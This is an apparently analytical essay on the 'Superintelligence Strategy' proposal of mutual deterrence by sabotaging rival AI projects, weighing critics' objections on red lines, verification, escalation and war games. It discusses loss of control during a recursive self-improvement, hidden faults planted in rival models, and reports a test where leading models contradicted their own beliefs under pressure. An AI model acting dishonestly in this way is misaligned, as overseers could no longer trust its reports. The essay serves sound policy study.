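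The United States could not easily protect an AGI data centre from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, adding several years, and would push the cost of the project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Expanding it later to hold ten times as many chips would be extremely hard. Cost alone might not stop a determined government, since the largest American technology companies already spend that much on AI infrastructure in a year. The extra years would probably matter more, because a country that delayed that long would lose the race to AGI.

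Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM is already "the default regime". In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks writes, slightly more cautiously, that states are "already approaching" such a situation. He was more cautious still in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and that China probably wasn't yet thinking this way. He expected leaders to take the danger seriously once they adopted what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school of thought, which holds that extremely powerful AI may arrive this decade.

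These statements are compatible if "default" means the situation rational governments will face once they understand the technology. But that reading also implies that in 2025 the two countries were vulnerable to each other without being deterred. China can't be deterred by a threat that nobody in Beijing expects, and it won't threaten sabotage itself unless its leaders believe superintelligence is possible.

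### What MAIM takes from nuclear deterrence

In another diagram, Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the Cold War. In both, the United States develops a dangerous technology and its rival follows. Mutual disarmament and a bid for dominance by either side are both unstable, which leaves mutual vulnerability as the only stable position. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore agree with Aschenbrenner that disarmament wouldn't last, but disagree with him about dominance, which he thinks a two-year lead could achieve. MAIM would exist alongside MAD, as another vulnerability the superpowers share.

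Under MAD, a country retaliates after it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it disrupts a threatening project before the project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't require a government to find out who sabotaged its project. A government that expects sabotage has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn who was responsible.

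They also ask less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, which has to prevent war indefinitely, while MAIM has to hold off a dangerous form of AI development for some years. They say it could be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence at any cost, because that government would have to spend money and time on protection instead of research.

### The escalation ladder

Strategists use the term escalation ladder for an ordered list of hostile steps. Herman Kahn made the idea famous in 1965 with a ladder of 44 rungs that ran from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* is much shorter:

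1. Espionage, to find out what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage that makes the project perform badly without revealing that anyone interfered.
3. Overt cyberattacks, which the victim can recognise as attacks.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium, as a precedent for covert sabotage. It argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary because a government could stop a project by less violent means. Hendrycks therefore wants the United States to get better at spying on foreign AI projects and disabling them with cyberattacks, so that a president would never have to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles. This approach makes sense in a crisis, but in ordinary times it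 might make interference more common, because governments interfere more readily when it is cheap and easy to deny.

Escalation also needs a starting point that everyone recognises. Superintelligence Strategy proposes sabotage as a response to an intelligence recursion in particular. Katzke and Futerman worry about this kind of sudden leap because it is the most likely route both to dominance and to loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if the threat were tied to something as vague as "AGI", a rival would learn very little from it. If a rival had a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human involvement, they write, disruption "would clearly be warranted".

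Hendrycks and Khoja don't want the red line to be perfectly sharp, though. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no country seems eager to test the threshold. The two would begin with some ambiguity and reduce it through regular talks. If those talks failed, a minor act of sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed a line. Critics doubt that such a line would work, mostly because AI research could become automated too gradually or too quickly.

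### Keeping the standoff stable

Most of the practical proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* are meant to stop a mistake from turning into a war. The paper calls for each country's readiness to sabotage a recursion to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about it and knows that the other knows. A government that suffered a cyberattack on one data centre would then be less likely to take it for the start of a general attack on the country.

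"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends that governments build large data centres far from cities. This resembles the nuclear strategy of city avoidance, which meant aiming missiles at military bases instead of at people. Hendrycks said in an interview that if a data centre shares its power supply with a city, an attack on one hurts the other. He wants attacks on AI projects to be precise enough that the victim can choose not to retaliate.

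Another proposal is that states shouldn't harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The reasoning is the same as that behind the ABM Treaty. A country with invulnerable data centres could start a recursion whenever it liked, so its rivals would have to attack before the defences were ready. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a government that fortified its project, refused inspections and ignored minor sabotage would have made its intentions clear.

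Hendrycks and colleagues ask a lot of the United States, which is ahead and has the most to protect. They want it to deliberately leave its most valuable laboratories exposed to its main rival. In return, it could threaten Chinese projects in a similar way, which is useful only if China might otherwise build superintelligence first or lose control of it. An American who was sure of winning would see little point in the trade. Hendrycks thinks that confidence is out of date, because by early 2025 the competition had become too close for the United States to count on a large lead.

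"Superintelligence Strategy" also calls for enough transparency for governments to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only answers customers' questions. Otherwise a nervous government might attack both. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, under which the United States, Russia and other countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The treaty is a reasonable model of rivals agreeing to be observed, but a discouraging one, because the United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia the following year.

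Inspections are harder, since an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory isn't running a recursion may also learn how its models work. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in conventional arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a facility's code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, so no foreign engineer would see the code. Governments could also use technology that confirms each chip's location. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the research on such methods since March 2025 as early but promising.

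AI inspectors would solve the secrecy problem only if both governments trusted them. Each would worry that the other had tampered with the inspector, or that the inspector was itself unreliable. The newsletter in which the Center for AI Safety announced the strategy also reported a test that gives some support to the second worry. Researchers from the center and Scale AI tested whether 30 leading models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and none stayed honest in more than half the cases. Those models are now old, and an inspector would have a narrower job than a chatbot, but two suspicious governments would still want much better evidence before they relied on an AI inspector's reports.

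Agreements come last in this scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would never accept a halt in development that nobody could enforce, but governments that can already spy on and sabotage one another have some means of enforcing one. The threat of sabotage also gives each country a reason to admit inspectors, because it is safer from attack if it can prove its data centres are harmless.

### How the standoff would end

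Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a period of deterrence will ease tensions between the great powers, as détente did between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s, and that these powers could then develop superintelligence through a slow, jointly supervised intelligence recursion. Hendrycks told Frazier that states might accept such a recursion if it involved several countries and clearly shared the benefits, but that this would be "much later on".

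"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a recursion must go slowly because at full speed it would by default escape control, even with the best existing safeguards. Controlling a recursion requires controlling its first step, and developers can't fully rely on the safeguards they put on current models. Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing it and fixing the failures they find. But nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages of a recursion, because a single failed test could be catastrophic.

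"Superintelligence Strategy" doubts that researchers could solve the control problem once and then leave AI systems to develop better AI on their own. It compares this process, which it calls an intelligence recursion, to a large institution that can drift from its mission, so people have to keep watching and correcting it. A slow recursion would give them time to do so.

"Superintelligence Strategy" takes its standard for acceptable risk from the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's scientists feared that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. The scientists calculated that the real risk was lower, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near this standard. They fear that officials afraid of losing a race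 would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit, just as some Americans said during the Cold War that they would be "better dead than Red".

The story is doubtful, because Compton gave the figure years after the war, and Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, always maintained that the atmosphere could not have ignited. The comparison is also hard to apply, because physicists could work out the danger from laws they understood, while nobody can calculate the chance that a recursion will escape control. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he put the chance of AI ending in catastrophe at about 50 per cent, down from about 80 per cent some years earlier, and that it helped to have more of a strategy. With estimates this high, a limit close to three in a million would rule out a recursion for a very long time.

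Joint supervision might enforce that delay. Each government could still sabotage the project if it disliked what it saw, so each would have something like a veto. That would reassure a cautious government but frustrate one that urgently wanted the benefits. The standoff would have to survive disagreements about when to begin and how fast to go, which are much the same disagreements that make governments race.

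### Secure against terrorists, but not against China

Deterrence works only on people who have something to lose, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the most dangerous AI away from what they call rogue actors, such as terrorist groups, who might not care about retaliation. They think the United States and China could cooperate on this even while they compete, because neither gains if a terrorist can design a virus. The great powers reached a similar conclusion about germ warfare when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

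The proposals follow the methods governments use for nuclear and chemical materials. Governments would track advanced AI chips, which cost $30,000 or more each, and stop smugglers from selling them to dangerous buyers. Companies would guard model weights closely and build safeguards into their products so that customers couldn't use them to make weapons. Hendrycks doesn't think this would be much of a burden, and said testing a model for such misuse takes about a week before release. However, he has an interest in thinking so, because he advises Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on safety.

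Superintelligence Strategy recommends protecting AI models from terrorists and criminals without trying to make the laboratories secure against a superpower. That would be around level 3 on the Google DeepMind security scale that Aschenbrenner cites, one level below what he thinks the country needs.

Hendrycks doesn't think laboratories could soon become secure against a superpower, and he thinks the attempt would badly damage American AI research. Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the top researchers at the leading laboratories. Many have family in China whom the government could threaten, though he isn't accusing them of spying. A laboratory that secure would probably have to dismiss them, and would lose still more people by requiring security clearances and moving everyone to a closed site. He also says China can already see nearly everything that happens inside the American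 companies.

Hendrycks also thinks that laboratories China couldn't penetrate would make the situation more dangerous. A government that can see into its rival's laboratories can tell an ordinary new product from an intelligence recursion. If it suddenly lost that access, it would have to guess, and might attack because it guessed wrong. Aschenbrenner wants to secure the laboratories to preserve the American lead, while Hendrycks and his colleagues would rather give up some of that lead than make China so nervous.

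*Superintelligence Strategy* leaves room for the theft that Aschenbrenner fears most, because spies who can observe a recursion may also be able to steal the model behind it. If China stole the model, the United States would have to notice a Chinese recursion in time and be ready to sabotage it. The plan also assumes that a company's security can stop skilled criminals without stopping Chinese intelligence. That seems feasible because great powers have far more resources than criminals, but AI could narrow the gap by making hacking easier.

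### Competing in everything else

*Superintelligence Strategy* favors continued US competition with China. Hendrycks told Frazier that companies would go as fast as they could, and that governments should channel the rivalry into chips, robots and drones. He pointed out that Washington and Moscow competed for decades without either trying to regain a nuclear monopoly.

Hendrycks regards chips as the main American advantage over China. He said the two countries had similar models and similar amounts of data. The United States and its allies provide more than 90 per cent of the value of an advanced AI chip, but the supply chain ends in Taiwan. Many forecasters put the chance that China invades the island this decade at 20 per cent or more. Hendrycks complained that Americans were "sleepwalking" towards this, while China was spending about $50 billion a year on its own chip industry, roughly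 the total for the American CHIPS Act. Superintelligence Strategy recommends moving more chip manufacturing and drone production to the United States.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also calls for the armed forces to use AI widely and for laws that make AI agents behave acceptably. Hendrycks would hold agents to the standard that courts already apply to a reasonable person, and he expects lawsuits to push companies to supervise their agents. Governments would also have to help people whose jobs AI automates, because political turmoil weakens a country abroad.

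These aims are in some tension with deterrence. A country with far more chips than its rivals is better placed to attempt a recursion, so China might see an American chip lead as preparation for one, even if Washington repeatedly denied it. *Superintelligence Strategy* would presumably answer that inspections could settle the matter.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people could lose control of AI even if it never recursively improves itself. As companies and armies hand over more decisions to AI to keep up with their competitors, they may become unable to function without it, and no human may really direct what happens. Sabotage would not prevent this, because there would be no single project to attack. Yet if every major power followed the paper's advice to adopt AI throughout its armed forces, they would bring on the competition the paper describes. Preventing this would probably require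 rivals to agree on limits to which decisions armies may automate.

### Whether the authors are advocating attacks

Some critics call the threat of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that a government that tries to build superintelligence on its own is seeking total power over everyone else, and that other governments are entitled to preserve the balance. They think such an attempt could count as an act of war. They accept that most people don't yet see it that way but expect opinions to change, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

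Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that the danger exists whether or not anyone writes about it. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect leaders to consider sabotage without encouragement once they realise what superintelligence could do. On this view, the proposal is meant to bring some order to what governments would do anyway, by getting them to discuss red lines and start with the mildest responses.

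This defence is only partly convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues make recommendations as well as predictions, and their allies presented the paper that way. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* quotes the fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, who described the paper as "a call to action" and not a theoretical exercise. Anyone who supports deterrence also has to accept that a government might carry out its threat, since nobody would fear the threat otherwise.

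The authors clearly don't want missile strikes, and most of their proposals would make them less likely. But they favor more than the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a government pursued superintelligence despite warnings, other states should respond with escalating interventions to show that they were serious. They are therefore recommending some actual sabotage in that situation, and this relies on the target recognizing that a limited attack is limited.

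## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

Most critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* agree that a government might want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project, but they doubt that the threat would stop anyone from starting one. They published their objections in the spring and summer of 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who had been one of the critics, reviewed the exchange that December in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*.

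Delaney breaks the case for deterrence into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is the likely saboteur, though he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If China expects that, it will attack American AI development and set it back by at least six months (60 per cent).
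- If China does so, the United States will back down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so the researcher multiplies them to get about 25 per cent. The probabilities are his own guesses, and a reader who substituted different ones got about 60 per cent for milder sabotage such as hacking.

Delaney's 25 per cent figure is closer to the chance that sabotage slows an American project than to the chance that fear of sabotage prevents one. He counts China as having acted only if its attacks cause the delay, but if the threat worked perfectly, China would never have to attack.

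### Whether China would expect to be dominated

Superintelligence might not let one country dominate the rest. Peter Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI may keep improving slowly enough for countries to adapt, with China about six months behind. China could also steal American models, or protect its nuclear forces well enough for them to survive a first strike.

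In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge AI advantage couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal. The defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep launch systems off any network, and the attacker can't test its plan in the real world.

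Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its benefits to take years to appear in usable weapons or products. If he is right, China has little reason to sabotage American AI, but the United States also has little reason to race for dominance.

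Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn even a gap of a few months into an overwhelming lead. They note that leading AI companies plan to automate research, and argue that states can't base their security on the hope that those companies are wrong. I think this is a good reason for a government to watch its rivals and prepare, but a much weaker reason to attack a nuclear power, because if the fear is mistaken, an attack would do far more harm than preparation.

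Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. There is little evidence about what those beliefs are. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. One of his readers doubts that party leaders would ever be sure enough to risk a war, because their own technology executives would keep telling them that China was only slightly behind. Another reader puts the chance that China will worry enough to sabotage American AI at 90 per cent, since leaders could want to weaken a rival without believing that AI would give it total dominance.

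If Beijing doesn't see American superintelligence as a mortal threat, somebody would have to persuade it for MAIM to work. Delaney includes raising China's concern among the policies that follow from preferring MAIM to an American race. An American official would find it hard to explain why the United States should make its main rival more afraid of it.

### Red lines and the speed of a recursion

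In an April 2025 essay for MIRI, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the deterring country must be able to see the crossing, and both must know in advance where the line lies. The other four are that the deterring country has the means to carry out its threat, that it has the will, that the threatened penalty outweighs the gain from crossing, and that the rival responds to incentives.

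Abecassis thinks the red line Hendrycks proposes, fully automated AI research, comes too late. AI that can write ordinary software can also write AI software, so a country could switch from permitted to forbidden work with very little warning, and AI might then improve itself too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. He also worries that a country could hand research over to machines gradually, a tactic strategists call salami slicing, and never give its rival an obvious moment to object. Even a model's developers, who would know more than foreign spies, can't predict exactly what it will be able to do, and its abilities keep growing after training as people find better ways to use it.

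Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection about speed by saying that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. If that proved wrong, governments could use inspections to agree on earlier red lines with a wider margin. They respond to the objection about vagueness by pointing out that laws requiring people to act "reasonably" still constrain them. Delaney adds that nobody has announced exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

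I think a red line can work even if it is somewhat vague. However, a laboratory's move from automating 60 per cent of its research to 70 per cent would not be visible to everyone, as a jet crossing a border is. The red line would work best if AI improved at a moderate speed, which nobody can choose in advance. Very fast recursive improvement would be over before a rival could react, while very slow improvement would offer no clear occasion for sabotage and might not produce a dangerous lead.

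Abecassis also finds the case for inspections circular. Governments need inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the red line, but under MAIM they would get inspections by threatening sabotage over a line they can't yet monitor. He suspects they would have to threaten something else, such as data centres that have nothing to do with dangerous research, which would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, because governments already spy on one another and could start with that intelligence, though its usefulness depends on how much the spies can see.

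Abecassis would move the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips, or the gathering of large amounts of computing power in data centres. Spies and satellites can monitor both much more easily. But countries would be less willing to agree, because they would have to give up far more than recursive self-improvement, including much of the ordinary benefit of better AI. The result would be close to the enforced halt that his colleagues at MIRI propose.

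### Seeing what a rival is doing

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on watching things that may not matter most. Satellites can find data centres and sales records can reveal chips, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data might matter just as much and would leave no such trace. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

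Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for analysts to follow, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are building advanced models, some at several sites. A country that feared sabotage would also have reason to hide its progress and perhaps to spread false information suggesting it was behind.

He describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and needlessly sabotage the project, or it might miss a new model design and let China build superintelligence unopposed. A government that knew it could miss the decisive moment would be tempted to act on weak evidence.

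Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say the race itself causes the problem, which would exist without MAIM. I find this partly convincing. Frightened governments would be guessing about each other anyway, but Hendrycks also wants them to build better tools for disabling foreign AI projects, and a government with such tools can do more harm when it guesses wrong. MAIM's talks and inspections might make up for this if they came first. If the cyberweapons were ready years before inspections began, the world would probably be more dangerous than it is now.

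The two countries may also differ in how well they can monitor each other's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime and concludes that it would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Arnold thinks monitoring is easier for China, because American laboratories are poorly protected while Chinese companies work closely with a secretive state. Released Chinese model weights help American analysts, but they don't show what a laboratory is still building. If China could recognise an American recursion but the United States couldn't recognise a Chinese one, the United States would leave its own projects exposed and get little protection in return.

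A government deciding whether to attack would surely do better with good information than with bad, although in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, accurate knowledge of rivals' progress can tempt a developer that is behind to cut back on safety.

### Who did it, and how the victim would respond

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own missiles will very probably survive, and very probably hit their targets. Nuclear weapons rarely escape their owners' control. And everyone understands all of this. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI sabotage fails to meet some of these conditions and that it is uncertain whether it meets the rest. For instance, an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, so the victim of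 a cyberattack might blame the wrong state.

Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong standard, because sabotage sets a project back regardless of who carried it out. They also observe that nuclear deterrence survived even though real conditions often fit its assumptions poorly.

That answers the objection for the country building superintelligence, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation might deter the saboteur. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as proof that a vague red line can work. If it has helped to protect the power grid, it should help to protect data centres too.

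China could avoid retaliation by hiding its role. That makes the threat of minor sabotage more believable, but it defeats one purpose of early sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja want to use to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A company whose chips fail for no apparent reason may replace them without suspecting sabotage. To send a warning, the saboteur has to let the victim work out what happened and why, which risks retaliation.

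A victim could also wrongly suspect a foreign government. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. If governments took MAIM seriously, officials in that position would naturally suspect sabotage by China first.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

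Developers monitor a model's performance during training and regularly save copies. Abecassis writes that if someone interferes, developers can return to the last good copy. He estimates that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. A similar attack on AI chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware in buildings run by different companies, and operators could stop it by turning off the power.

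Missile strikes have a similar problem. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and concludes that the basic threat isn't credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that data centres and the chip supply chain would be slow and expensive to defend. Delaney suggests a cheaper attack. China could plant hidden faults in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and the American armed forces might be afraid to rely on them. This could delay the military advantage that makes superintelligence worth racing for, without destroying any chips.

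Theft might serve the same purpose as sabotage. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* said that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That would protect China from American dominance, but it would not reduce the risk of loss of control, since two countries would then have a model capable of recursive self-improvement.

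Sabotage may also get harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are sympathetic to deterrence, warn that AI-assisted monitoring could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. One of Delaney's readers expects better algorithms to make sabotage harder too. If training costs fall by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could train one at a secret site.

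Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that MAIM could hold for some years, so these forecasts don't refute it. But the forecasts mean that the governments would have to set up inspections during those years, because the threat of sabotage would be weakening.

### Losing a project and giving it up

The most important objection for a government deciding whether to race comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). They write in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that halting one's own AI development would have "essentially the same costs" as suffering a MAIM attack, since the country loses the programme either way. Racing at least gives the country a chance of escaping attack and winning, which it would give up by holding back.

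Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government values holding back at 0, dominating its rivals at 100 and losing control of its AI at −500. It thinks a race it wins has a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. If nobody interferes, racing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40.

Now suppose that a rival stops the project with probability *s*. If the government loses only the project, it ends up at 0, the same as if it had held back. Racing is then worth 40(1 − *s*), which is more than 0 unless the rival is certain to stop the project.

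The result changes if sabotage also brings a penalty, *c*, such as sanctions or damage to the power grid. Racing is then worth 40(1 − *s*) − *cs*, where *s* is the chance of sabotage, and the government does better to hold back only if *s* is above 40/(40 + *c*). That threshold is 80 per cent with a penalty of 10 and 50 per cent with a penalty of 40.

Two changes to the assumptions make deterrence harder. First, a government may fear that if it holds back, its rival will win, which makes holding back worth −20. It may also fear that being sabotaged would leave it in the same position, with the penalty added. Second, sabotage may only delay the project, leaving it with half its original value (20).

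| What sabotage costs | Chance needed to deter, if holding back is safe | If holding back is worth −20 | If a sabotaged project keeps half its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project alone | Certainty | Certainty | No chance is enough |
| The project and a penalty of 10 | Above 80% | Above 86% | No chance is enough |
| The project and a penalty of 40 | Above 50% | Above 60% | Above 67% |

The fear of losing control matters at least as much as the penalty. With these payoffs, racing isn't worthwhile even without sabotage once the chance of losing control exceeds one in six. At 15 per cent, a race without sabotage is worth only 10, so a penalty of 10 deters racing once the chance of sabotage exceeds 50 per cent, rather than 80 per cent. Evidence that a recursion is hard to control could therefore do as much to deter a government as a better cyberweapon.

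Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a government determined to race might choose less dangerous methods if rivals threatened sabotage specifically in response to a recursion. They doubt that any government would race regardless of the consequences if it expected sabotage.

A stronger reply is that MAIM asks a country to give up only a bid for dominance through something like a recursion, not AI altogether. A country that holds back keeps its data centres and the ordinary AI services that run on them, while one that races and is attacked may lose those as well as whatever it spent on the project. So a sabotaged country probably loses more than one that held back, and the penalty in the example is unlikely to be zero.

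The penalty from sabotage may be small next to the hope of dominating the world. Abecassis concludes that a serious penalty would have to come from attacks on targets unrelated to the project, or from a wider conflict. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an attempt fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to inflict harm even if the attempt succeeds. They usually consider denial more stable. If sabotage can only delay a project, MAIM has to rely more on punishment, which makes it much harder to defend as a milder alternative to war.

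The country making the threat must also decide whether an attack is worth the risk. Suppose, again only for illustration, that China values American dominance at −100, loss of control at −500 and a nuclear war at −1,000. An American project with a 10 per cent chance of losing control is then worth −140 to China if it is certain to reach superintelligence. If an attack would stop the project for good, China does better by attacking as long as the chance that this leads to nuclear war is below 14 per cent. If China thinks the project has only an even chance of reaching superintelligence, the limit falls to 7 per cent. A hidden cyberattack might well stay below that limit, but a missile strike on American soil probably wouldn't.

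### Early or mistaken strikes

Rehman and colleagues predicted in March 2025 that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because each government would study the other's research with near-paranoia, not knowing when the critical moment had come. Arnold describes how this could escalate. A government that thinks its rival is about to sabotage it has a reason to strike first, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier.

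Missiles would be especially easy to misread. Delaney notes that China seems to have no missile able to reach the United States that Americans would know to be non-nuclear. A president who saw one heading for a data centre in Texas would have to decide within minutes whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Secret cyberattacks bring a different danger, according to Rendall and colleagues. A country could enter a confrontation without realising that an enemy had already compromised its systems, and so overestimate its own strength.

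Hendrycks and Khoja again answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from building superintelligence. They think a weak AI power such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. In their view, an agreed escalation ladder makes war less likely because it gives a frightened government milder options and its target time to stop.

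Some critics say that nobody would dare to attack, and others that governments would attack too readily. Both could be true of different attacks. Hacking is cheap and deniable, so governments may use it too freely, while missile strikes are so dangerous that threats to launch them may not be believed. MAIM would then lead to plenty of minor sabotage but have little power to stop a determined country. One of Delaney's readers expects roughly this outcome, with persistent low-level attacks delaying superintelligence by a few years at most.

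The RAND critics would rather remove the temptation to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and harden its data centres so that an attack would fail. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to be resilient enough to survive the arrival of AGI, whichever country gets there first. Mueller and Mazarr wrote the 2025 critique with Rehman, so these proposals come from a small group.

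Mazarr's plan, which combines hardened buildings with a promise not to attack, would reassure China only if it didn't fear the work inside those buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja would expect China to see the hardening as preparation for a recursion, in which AI improves itself. If Mazarr is right that AI will improve gradually, his plan is better. But if a recursion could produce an overwhelming lead within months, a promise not to attack would protect the country that broke the balance, and its rival would probably ignore the promise.

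*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that an American project plan for a nuclear-armed rival threatening attacks up to and including nuclear strikes, in as much detail as the United States planned for nuclear war between 1961 and 2003. It also recommends that if the project pauses because of an imminent catastrophe, the United States tell China and, ideally, offer verifiable evidence of the danger.

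### Formal models and war games

Two models by RAND researchers reach similar conclusions about the race but treat sabotage differently. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one with fewer precautions, and assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI. Both are more likely to speed up if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. If the risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

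Neither country can attack the other in this model, so the model doesn't test MAIM. It does suggest that MAIM would have to work by making the advantage of being first smaller or less certain. The model also assumes that somebody always gets AGI, which rules out the result Hendrycks wants, in which both countries wait.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models games in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest game, cooperation gives the two countries the fastest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because players who expect to meet again often cooperate more easily. Root finds conditions for cooperation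 only when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

Root's result supports the prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage one another by default. It doesn't support the hope that the threat alone would be enough to deter them, because the countries in his game carry out the sabotage. As in the example above, the shared fear of AI itself is also an important reason for restraint in his game.

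Abecassis reports that in two war games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides continued, but more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development, though he admits his sample is limited.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes another game, in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The game's developers say this has become a growing concern. They also found that disrupting the supply of chips slowed progress without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

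I wouldn't put much weight on these games, because players face no real consequences if the sabotage escalates and the organizers largely decide how well a cyberattack works. But the games count against the idea that players who understand the danger will hold back, since these players understood it well enough to attack each other and raced anyway.

### What governments have done before

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which escalated from Stuxnet to the bombing of enrichment sites in June 2025. The campaign shows that governments will escalate, but also that the threat deterred Iran poorly. Iran rebuilt after Stuxnet and went on enriching uranium for more than a decade, despite sanctions, sabotage and the killing of its scientists. Similarly, after Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more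 secret programme.

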